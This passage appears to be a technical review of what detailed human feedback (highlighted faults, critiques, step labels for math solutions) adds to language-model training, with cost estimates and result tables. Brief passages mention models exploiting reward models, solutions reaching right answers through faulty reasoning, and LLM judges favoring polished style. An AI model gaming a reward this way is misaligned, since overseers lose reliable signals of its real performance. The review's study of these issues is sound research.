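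In support, they cite *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) as finding that spelling out reasons adds little work, but that study found that it roughly doubled the time. Annotators decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with or without highlighting the phrases that justified their decision. Highlighting multiplied the time per kilobyte of text by 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 for the four annotators. The study's rates imply that each highlight added about 5 to 11 seconds, even though annotators didn't have to tick reasons. Zaidan and colleagues called this a low overhead because annotators were marking between 5 and 11 phrases per review, and because doing both tasks together was faster than doing them separately.

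In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues repeated the exercise with 332 online participants and got a similar result. Highlighting reasons for the verdict took about 2.5 times as long as giving the verdict alone, and highlighting evidence on both sides took 3.8 times as long. They point out that highlighting reasons is therefore worthwhile only if it helps as much as collecting 2.5 times as many verdicts without highlights. In the long-answer study, the corresponding figure is 1.09.

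Sullivan's participants were almost unanimous about whether each film review was positive, so a reader could often decide after a few lines, and searching for evidence was extra work. Ranking two long answers against a source document takes about seven minutes and leaves annotators much less sure. Marking therefore seems to add proportionally less time when the verdict is harder to reach. But this comparison is across different studies and tasks, and the 9% overhead comes from a small group of annotators with no published margin of error. It would be unwise to plan for an overhead that low without timing a few dozen items first.

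Although choosing the better answer was harder than marking faults, annotators' marks were no more consistent than their choices. CH-Wang and colleagues measured moderate agreement on which answer was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and negligible agreement on the exact passages and reasons. They argue that this is not real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and annotators might well endorse marks they had not made. Google tested something similar in a translation re-annotation experiment, where experts kept about two-thirds of another person's marks unchanged. CH-Wang and colleagues did not run such a check, so carelessness could explain some of the variation. Since each chain follows one annotator's marks, a different annotator would have produced a different chain.

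### Whether the human marks were needed

The biggest gap in the study is the lack of a control in which the 8B model rewrites its answers without human marks, or with marks it made itself, and the team trains on those rewrites. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 169 points comes from the human marks and how much from training on an answer and its revision. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could supply the marks and that they have not tried it.

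Other experiments show that revision can help without human marks. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to 32,000 answers from an 8B Llama model, then trained the Llama model to prefer the revised versions. This worked better than training it on pairs of answers that GPT-4 Turbo had only judged, or on pairs with fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers as the winners. The second comparison shows that the benefit did not come only from the stronger model's writing. They argue that two separate answers differ in many irrelevant ways, while a light revision differs from the original mainly in the things that make it better. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, likewise trained on minimal edits by Claude 2 and got better results than ordinary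 RLHF.

A model can also improve its own answers to some extent. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used one language model both to revise answers and to decide whether each revision was better, stopping when it preferred the previous version. An 8B Llama model trained on the final versions won about 70% of comparisons with the same model trained on the original answers. This figure is not comparable with the 73% from the marking study, because GPT-4 was the judge and the baseline model was trained to imitate unrevised answers, not trained on human rankings.

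The closest thing to the missing control is an experiment by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise faulty answers, with and without feedback about the fault. Some faults were errors they had planted in good answers, such as a reversed condition in code. Others came from real conversations in which a user had complained.

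| Share of faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, 8B model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real complaints, 8B model | 26% | 53% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |

An 8B model, the size that CH-Wang and colleagues used, fixed roughly twice as many faults with feedback, so the human marks probably contributed a good part of the gain in their study. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, found most of the faults by itself, and feedback helped it more with real complaints than with planted errors. If this pattern holds, human marks will lose value for faults that models can already find, but not for the others. The figures for real complaints are rough because the automatic check of whether a fault had been fixed agreed only weakly with human checkers on that data. The experiment also stopped at revision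 and did not train a model on the results.

Results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues raise a doubt about using models as judges. They looked at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and the revision without it had not. On real complaints, a strong LLM judge chose the fixed answer in only 54% of cases for the 8B model and 34% for the larger one. It often chose the version with better style. A test that relies on such a judge can therefore miss what the human marks contributed and overrate revisions that only polish the text. The marking study is less exposed to this problem because its human judges ranked the models in much the same order as the model judge did.

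Many researchers have moved away from paying people to mark passages. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes having people mark individual words as an early proof of concept that is too labor-intensive for modern training, and its method learns detailed rewards from labels on whole answers. *Text2Grad* (2025) has GPT-4o mark the passages for about a tenth of a cent per sample, compared with $1.65 for a human worker in 2023. At those prices, paying people to mark answers is worthwhile mainly for faults that the models miss.

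### When the extra detail did not help

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested detailed feedback on generated images and got a different result. They had about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for how satisfied they were with it as a depiction of the prompt. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, photorealistic or faithful to the nouns in the prompt, then combined them into an overall score.

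The direct model predicted people's ratings better when each model had the same number of images, and its lead grew when the team assumed that every attribute took as much effort to collect as an overall rating. That assumption overstated the effort of collecting attributes. In a later test, people took 52.7 seconds to compare two images overall and between 12.8 and 56.1 seconds to compare them on one attribute. All eight image-quality attributes together took about three and a half times as long as one overall judgment, not eight times. A more accurate estimate would not have changed the outcome, since the direct model was ahead even before the team accounted for effort.

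The advantage was smaller when people compared the images each model would choose. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure in the other 49.5%. So the detailed feedback did not help, but it did no obvious harm to the final images.

Several features of the experiment could explain this. People gave the overall ratings, but AI models supplied the attribute scores, which may not match the scores a person would have given. The attribute models also had to pass everything they learned through the listed attributes, so they lost information about anything else people cared about.

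A second experiment supports the last explanation. Collins and colleagues invented a rule for labelling images good or bad based on whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a reward model that learned those three attributes beat one that learned only the final label. Adding the other attributes made little difference, and performance dropped sharply when the team used only the others.

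The image study also used scores, which give less detail than highlighting. A low score for distortion identifies the fault but not its location, so it cannot direct a model to the faulty part as a highlighted sentence can. The study is therefore weaker evidence against span marking and more relevant to the choice of fault categories. Wu and colleagues chose three categories that suited factual questions. CH-Wang and colleagues built their list of reasons from a pilot in which three annotators explained their marks on 100 answers in their own words. The researchers expect tutoring, advice and computer code to each need a new list. The 36 extra seconds per pair do not include this preparation, which a team would have to repeat for each new kind of work.

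## Written critiques and edits as training data

A highlight shows where an answer is wrong, and a written criticism can also explain how to fix it. Writing even a sentence of criticism takes an expert longer than giving a score, so the model has to learn more from it to justify the extra time.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which the researchers wrote comments on 100 InstructGPT summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT used each comment to produce 20 revisions, and software picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the 100 chosen revisions. On new posts, judges preferred its summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a copy of GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries. This comparison used only 100 posts, and each figure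 had a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

### From a hundred critiques to five thousand

A larger experiment did not reproduce the early success with 100 comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to work on 5,000 posts. For each post, the same person chose the better of two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A model trained on 100 revisions did worse than the model that had written the original summaries. The researchers suspect that the comments explain the different result, because their own had often stated what the summary should include, while the hired annotators' comments were more varied.

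With all 5,000 posts, the critiques did help. Judges compared each model's summaries with the hired annotators' summaries, which were much better than the ones Reddit users wrote.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 imitating the original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 imitating the annotators' ideal summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 imitating revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |
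| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The best result, in the last row, used both kinds of feedback, because its reward model learned from the annotators' comparisons. That row comes from a separate round of judging. Comparisons alone also did better than critiques alone, although the reward model needed 64 summaries to choose from each time. The project cost $40,000, including the tests, but the researchers do not break this down by task, so the relative price of critiques and comparisons is unknown.

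Some of the benefit of the critiques came simply from asking for a revision. Judges preferred the revision to the original 59% of the time when the model revised without a comment, and 64% of the time when it had one. The comments had a clearer effect on the specific fault they pointed out, which the model fixed 31% of the time without the comment and 50% with it.

A developer can turn criticism into a training signal by training a model to imitate revisions, a critic to write comments, or a reward model to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. NVIDIA has tried all three in HelpSteer, a series of public datasets of human judgments.

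### Scores, choices and reasons for the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three kinds of feedback on the same pairs of answers for the second dataset in the series. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and justified their choice, typically in about 100 words. The guidelines put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, but included very little about how to write the justification.

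The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of feedback and tested it on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 84.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons with their strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 93.7% |
| Verdict only, given as text | 90.0% |
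| Justification followed by verdict, given as text | 88.1% |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful, and using both worked slightly better. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons added information missing from the ratings. Collecting them probably took little extra time, since the annotators had already read both answers.

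Adding the justifications made the model less accurate. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because in both the model reads the two answers together and writes its verdict as text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out itself than by copying human explanations. The training method may also have lowered accuracy, because it rewards the model for reproducing about 100 words of someone's prose, of which only a few give the verdict.

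On difficult chat questions, the category closest to the training data, the model trained on justifications scored 82.2%, compared with 80.0% for verdicts alone. The justifications lowered accuracy most in mathematics and code, from 90.9% to 84.9%. Using up to three people's justifications per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1% to 88.1%. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset, or more structured comments, could give a different result.

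### Detail that training throws away

Developers do not always use all the detail they collect. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta asked annotators to say whether the better answer was significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better, and encouraged them to edit that answer. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two grades and discarded the rest. It had also stopped using preference strength in the reward model's loss, so the grades only determined which pairs to keep. The edits gave Meta some extra comparisons, because it ranked an edited answer above the original winner.

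Dropping close pairs is a reasonable way to remove noise, but strength can do more than that. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons with three versions of the loss. If a and b are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, σ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the losses are

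ignoring strength: −log σ(a − b)

requiring a larger lead: −log σ(a − b − m)

weighting by strength: −m × log σ(a − b)

The table shows the loss when the chosen answer leads by one point.

| Version | "Slightly better" pair | "Much better" pair | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring strength | 0.31 | 0.31 | 91.5% |
| Requiring a larger lead | 0.69 | 2.13 | 91.5% |
| Weighting by strength | 0.31 | 0.94 | 92.7% |

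The second version, which Meta had used for Llama 2, did no better here than ignoring strength. The third version gained 1.2 points from the same annotations. A developer who tried only the second might have concluded that asking annotators about strength was a waste of their time.

### One person criticises, another edits

NVIDIA gave comments a larger role in its next dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It recruited more than 7,000 annotators and required relevant qualifications for science and coding tasks. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences in each comment, starting with how helpful the answer was. A separate group then edited the answers using the comments from the three people who agreed most. NVIDIA did not send this group answers that most annotators had called perfect, or answers so poor that they needed a complete rewrite. The dataset has comments on 81,642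 answers and edits of 14,461.

Dividing the work caused a problem, as many editors at first ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. NVIDIA had some of these edits redone and used the rejected versions as examples of bad editing.

The team trained one model to write comments and another to edit, then ran both on new answers. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions whose answers are scored by a model, this raised Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. NVIDIA's stronger model rose only from 85.0 to 87.0. With more drafts and comments per question, the system reached 91.0. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts took about the same computing and scored 88.5. Training NVIDIA's model to imitate the system's best answers raised its score to 88.4 without any commenting or editing at the time of use.

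The comments seem to have mattered more on hard questions. The team trained another editor on the same edits but without the comments. This editor scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while the editor that used comments scored 86.4 and the unedited answers scored 85.0. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, the editor without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but the pattern is plausible because a model can often improve an answer to an easy question without being told what is wrong.

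### Turning comments into yes-or-no labels

NVIDIA made the same comments more useful for reward models by breaking them into short labels. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert each comment into labels such as "code readability: no", then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer met a given standard. They report that reward models trained this way can beat ones trained on comparisons of the same answers, although the test matched only the data and not the cost.

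The filter kept a label only if every annotator who commented on the answer had made a similar point, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million labels. This removes careless remarks and personal tastes, but it also removes comments about real faults that only one person noticed, which could be the most valuable comments on work that is hard to judge. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a less drastic approach for creative writing, in which Gemini 3 Flash merges three annotators' comments, resolves conflicts and drops vague statements.

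### Where right-or-wrong rewards stall

Critiques may be most useful when a model can no longer learn from scores. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) studies this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the solutions that beat the group's average more likely. If every solution is wrong, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

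A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters stopped improving after about 120 training steps, and giving it eight times as many training problems did not help. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. Zhang and colleagues gave it three kinds of feedback on those failures and had it try again.

| Feedback | Failed problems solved on revision |
|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
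| The same, plus the correct final answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

The correct answer didn't help, presumably because it didn't show which part of the model's reasoning to change. The critiques helped a great deal even though only 60% of them were valid.

Critiques that locate errors can save a model many attempts. Suppose a solution has L steps and S options at each step. A model that learns only whether the final answer is right may have to try up to S^L combinations. If each critique identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time and needs at most about S × L attempts. With ten steps and five options, that is 50 attempts instead of about 9.8 million. Real critiques save fewer because they sometimes miss the error or report one that isn't there.

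When all of a model's solutions to a problem fail, Critique-GRPO uses critiques to produce revisions and adds some of these revisions to the training batch. On eight sets of reasoning problems, it raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 4.5 points over ordinary GRPO. The critiques came from models or simple rules, and the method also worked when the model criticised its own solutions. The results are therefore good evidence for detailed feedback, but not for paying people to write it, at least in mathematics.

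### Human critiques for a fifth of the data

Human critiques could still help to train models that write critiques. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA trained reward models to write a critique before scoring. The best of these scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, compared with 82.4% for the best ordinary reward model. But the critique-writing models started from a different base model and used over 100 times as much compute per judgment.

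Training such a model on verdicts alone has a weakness. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model with bad reasons will often pick the right answer and earn the reward anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 have human critiques from HelpSteer3 and the rest have only a verdict. They train a helper model on the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of each pair should cover. A second helper checks the reward model's critique against the list. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its quality is

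q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one misstated scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model receives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one, so plausible criticism cannot make up for a wrong verdict.

This method beat training on verdicts alone on all seven benchmarks, with both models that Li and colleagues tried. It also beat training a model to imitate the human critiques, an approach that had given NVIDIA disappointing results in 2024. Some of the gain may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model that turned the human critiques into key points and labels for training the helpers. The verdict-only dataset was also cheaper, and the experiment did not add verdicts to match the cost.

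No 2026 study seems to compare written human critiques with ratings at equal cost. The lengths of the HelpSteer3 texts suggest roughly what such a study should compare. A conversation and its two answers come to about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read. Typing two comments of average length would take nearly four more. If checking facts adds little time, a developer could get either comments on one pair of answers or choices between the answers in about two pairs for the same money. When the answers take longer to check, writing comments increases the total time by a smaller proportion.

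## Mathematics: checking every step or only the answer

Mathematics problems often come with an answer key, so a developer can label a model's final answer right or wrong without paying anyone to read the working. This is called an outcome label. Step labels mark each line of the working with a tick or a cross. They are the simplest kind of detailed critique because they include no explanation, so it is easy to count how many a project needs.

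Suppose a model has learned the false rule that a digit cancels if it appears in both the top and bottom of a fraction.

| Problem and solution | Outcome label | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| What is 13/39 of 180? Step 1: cancel the 3s, so 13/39 = 1/9. Step 2: 180 ÷ 9 = 20. | Wrong (the answer is 60) | Step 1 incorrect |
| What is 16/64 of 180? Step 1: cancel the 6s, so 16/64 = 1/4. Step 2: 180 ÷ 4 = 45. | Right | Step 1 incorrect |

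Training on the outcome labels discourages the rule in the first case but encourages it in the second, while training on the step labels discourages it in both. The step labels here stop at the first mistake, as they did in both of the main early experiments.

Real models make such mistakes too. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

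### Counting the labels

With N questions, n solutions to each and m steps per solution, checking every step takes about N × n × m labels. Checking only the final answers by hand takes N × n. If software can compare the answers with a key, the developer needs only N reference answers, however many solutions the model writes.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, calculate how many step labels are needed for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Its 7,473 training questions, with 100 solutions each and about 4.5 steps per solution, need 3,359,750 labels. The answer key gives the label for the last step of each solution, which leaves 2,619,923 steps to judge, or about 350 for every reference answer. Yu and colleagues got these judgments from GPT-4. On a small sample, GPT-4 agreed with three master's students 86%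 of the time, while the students agreed with each other 89% of the time.

A project that pays people to label solutions would not cover 100 for every question, so its ratio would be lower. The largest human labeling effort, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), covered about six solutions per problem and eleven steps per solution, or 67 labels per problem.

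The gap nearly disappears when there is no answer key. Lightman and colleagues point out that a person must then look for a solution's first mistake to decide whether it is correct. Someone who has found the mistake can record its position in a second or two. Step labels therefore take much more time than an automatic check, but little more than a careful human verdict on the same solution.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

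Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems that the model got wrong. The reasoning error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions had at least one wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and either a vote or a reward model decided which to submit.

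| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
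| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows show why the researchers separated the errors. Learning only from final answers gave almost the same accuracy as imitating full solutions but much worse reasoning, a difference that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

However, the human-written solutions are demonstrations, not step labels. The fourth and fifth rows compare the two kinds of label directly, but the differences are too small to mean much, since raters checked only 200 right answers per model. The step-trained reward model also learned from both kinds of label, because the team had only 1,560 solutions with human step labels and so used them to further train the outcome-trained reward model.

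The model in the last row was trained with only five worked examples and a signal from outcome labels, yet its reasoning error rate was only 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome-trained reward model's verdicts on individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step is probably easier for a model than working out the final answer. The researchers warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad reasoning is more likely to lead to a result that people approve of.

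### Eight hundred thousand human labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more labels and harder problems, taken from the MATH set of competition problems. Labellers marked each step of GPT-4's solutions as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. To join the project, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

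The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers collected nearly 1.09 million labels but left out those used for quality control and those from tasks that labellers could not complete. More than a quarter of the labels were therefore not used to train the reward model, and the size of the dataset understates the labelling work.

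The large-scale experiment trained one reward model on these labels and another on outcome labels, then used each to select the best of many solutions to each problem. The step-trained model selected a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, clearly beating the outcome-trained model. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

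These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome-trained model had more data, with a random sample of 100 solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the step-trained model had. Two other differences favoured the step-trained model. Its solutions were unusually informative, because most were wrong ones that an earlier version had rated highly, and the answer key used for the outcome labels gave credit to solutions that were right by luck. The outcome labels were also far cheaper than the step labels, since software produced them almost for free.

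For a cleaner test, the researchers used the large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers to train much smaller reward models. All the small models saw the same solutions. One group learned from labels for each step, another from the large model's label for the whole solution, and a third from the answer key. The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, from 1 solution per problem to 200. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution labels came second, probably because the large model marked down right answers with bad reasoning.

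This is close to a matched-cost comparison only for work without an answer key, where judging a solution takes about as much effort as finding its first mistake. With an answer key, a developer could spend the money for step labels on something else. A model's labels are also more consistent than people's, so human labels might have produced a smaller gain.

The team also used the smaller setup to measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. A preliminary reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions sent for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained. The high-scoring solutions with wrong answers must contain mistakes that the reward model missed. Labelling this selection was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. The method, which needs an answer key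 to identify wrong answers, is one way of choosing which items should get more detailed judgment. Retraining the preliminary model during the process brought no further gain.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why their results differ from DeepMind's. In their experiments, a few step labels performed about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only as the dataset grew.

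### Estimating step labels by sampling

Developers soon found a way to get step labels from the answer key. Math-Shepherd, a method published in late 2023, takes the solution up to a given step and has a model finish it several times. The score for that step is

score = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / (number of continuations)

The steps so far are probably sound if the model can still reach the right answer from them, and one of the steps is probably wrong if every continuation fails. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the same idea and notes that it takes no more human labelling than training on outcomes, because people supply only the reference answers.

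Testing every step this way takes a lot of computing time. A 16-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which reduces this number with a binary search. It first tests the solution after step 8. If any continuation succeeds, the first mistake must be in the second half, so the next test comes after step 12. If none succeeds, the next test comes after step 4. Four tests locate the mistake with 32 continuations. OmegaPRM also reuses continuations from earlier searches. With both techniques, it produced 75 times as many labels as testing every step with the same computing budget.

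Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 1.5 million of these labels and used it to weight a vote among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. A Gemini Pro model solved 69.4% of the problems this way, compared with 67.6% using a reward model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K and 67.2% using an unweighted vote. The automatic labels did at least as well as the human ones on this test, but their advantage was only nine problems. Part of it may come from the fact that PRM800K's labels cover GPT-4's mistakes, while the new ones cover Gemini's.

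### What the sampled labels miss

Sampling can underrate a sound step when a weak model fails to finish the solution, and overrate a wrong step when a strong model corrects the mistake later. Like checking only the final answer, it also misses faulty reasoning that produces a correct result. In the 16/64 example, every continuation from "16/64 = 1/4" could reach 45 through correct arithmetic, so the step with the false rule would get full marks.

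Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) measured how much this matters in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three sources of step labels and tested each version in two ways. In the first test, the model chose the best of eight solutions, and its choice was judged by the final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The ProcessBench score, out of 100, combines success on faulty solutions with success on sound ones.

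| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench, grade-school problems | ProcessBench, hardest problems | ProcessBench, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. On the best-of-eight test, the differences are small, and none of the reward models beat a simple vote, which scored 66.2%. A developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to pay for human labels. On ProcessBench, however, human labels were clearly best despite the smaller dataset, and they beat sampling only on harder problems. They also helped most on the olympiad-level sets, even though they covered only MATH.

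The researchers attribute the conflict to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working, which became more common as problems got harder. A reward model judged only by final answers gets no credit for rejecting such a solution. The hardest set of problems in ProcessBench has 259 of these solutions. A reward model trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels caught 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K caught 28.2%.

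Combining the two automatic sources of labels gave good results from less data. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which sampling and an LLM judge agreed on the position of the first error, which removed about 60% of the data. On ProcessBench, a reward model trained on the rest did much better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the LLM judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on labels filtered this way, none of them from humans, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench and caught 56% of the 259 deceptive solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to check the steps, averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench. So by early 2025 the 800,000 human labels no longer gave the best results, even on the test where they had beaten sampling.

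A model that already reasons well can also need fewer human labels. ThinkPRM, a verifier published in 2025, writes out its check of each step before giving a verdict. On several benchmarks, it beat conventional reward models trained on all the labels in PRM800K while using about 1% of them. *StepWiser* (2025) also trains a model to reason about each step, but it takes its labels from final answers and describes human step labelling as generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets. *SCAN* (2025) aims to reduce the noise in sampling and the amount of computing it requires.

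### What final answers can teach

Outcome labels, which mark only whether the final answer is right, also contain information about individual steps. If most solutions containing "13/39 = 1/9" end in a wrong answer, a model trained on those outcomes can learn to give that step a low score. Yu and colleagues show that such a model learns to estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

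That estimate can be more useful than a judgment of correctness. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and can easily make a valid calculation that doesn't help reach it. Yu and colleagues had a model propose 20 next steps at a time and keep the four partial solutions with the highest scores. The model solved 78.7% of the puzzles when the scores were learned from outcomes, but only 24% when they were learned from labels for correct arithmetic. It solved 77.7% when the labels also required progress towards 24. On GSM8K, where nearly all correct steps are also useful, the three methods scored between 69.0% and 70.7%. A project that pays for step labels therefore has to ask labelers about progress as well as correctness, as in the instructions for PRM800K.

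Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a more general result. They treat a solution as a series of H steps, each with its own hidden reward. Step labels reveal every reward, while an outcome label reveals only the total. Their method looks for the step rewards whose totals best fit the outcome labels, and then trains on these estimates as if they were real step labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

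error ≤ constant × H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / D)

The error is the difference between a new strategy's true and estimated average reward. D is the number of labelled solutions, and K is the number of reward functions the method considers. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new strategy is more likely than the old one to reach a given situation and take a given step there.

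Surprisingly, C refers to single steps. Suppose a new strategy is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice at each of ten steps, whatever happened before. It is then 1,024 times as likely to produce a fully correct solution. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals could require enough data to cover that gap, but in the new bound C is only 2. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are not fundamentally harder to learn from than step labels, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

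Those factors could still affect a budget. If solutions become twice as long, a developer needs eight times as many solutions to keep the bound constant, although actual training may need far fewer than the bound suggests.

The theorem also relies on assumptions that do not fully hold when language models do mathematics. The true reward function has to be among those the method considers, and the old solutions have to cover what the new strategy will do. Coverage is a problem because the situation at each step includes all the text written so far. Two solutions with different openings never reach the same situation again, so C can become as large as the factor for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing direct preference optimisation. When C is that large, the bound guarantees little, though the same coverage problem affects learning from step labels.

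The theorem also assumes that the outcome label equals the sum of the true step rewards, and this assumption matters more for human oversight. If cancelling the 6s deserves a penalty, the total for that solution should be lower. But grading by an answer key gives it full marks, and more labels of the same kind will not correct the mistake. The theorem supports using outcomes when the developer cares only about the outcome, or when a judge's overall verdict accounts for bad steps.

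In practice, training on outcomes alone has worked very well. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Its developers first trained a version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct final answers and for following the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American math competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The developers also tried reward models that score each step, but they abandoned them, partly because steps were hard to define and the model could learn to exploit the reward model.

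Outcome-only training needs some correct answers to learn from, so it stalls on problems that a model always fails. Critique-GRPO's automatic critiques helped on such problems.

### Where people's step labels still help

Paying people to label solution steps in bulk for training is now hard to justify when problems have an answer key. As of 2026, the case for human step labels is indirect and depends mainly on faults that automatic checks are likely to miss.

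Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that checking steps in order often finds a consequence of a mistake instead of its source. For example, a solution might start from a plausible but wrong equation, solve it correctly and end with a negative length. A checker who marks the negative length has found a real problem but blamed the wrong step. The researchers propose also asking whether each step can support the next, and then working back to the source. People who label steps may have to do the same. Stopping at the first step that looks wrong, as the PRM800K labellers did, saves reading time but could put labels on the wrong steps in harder work.

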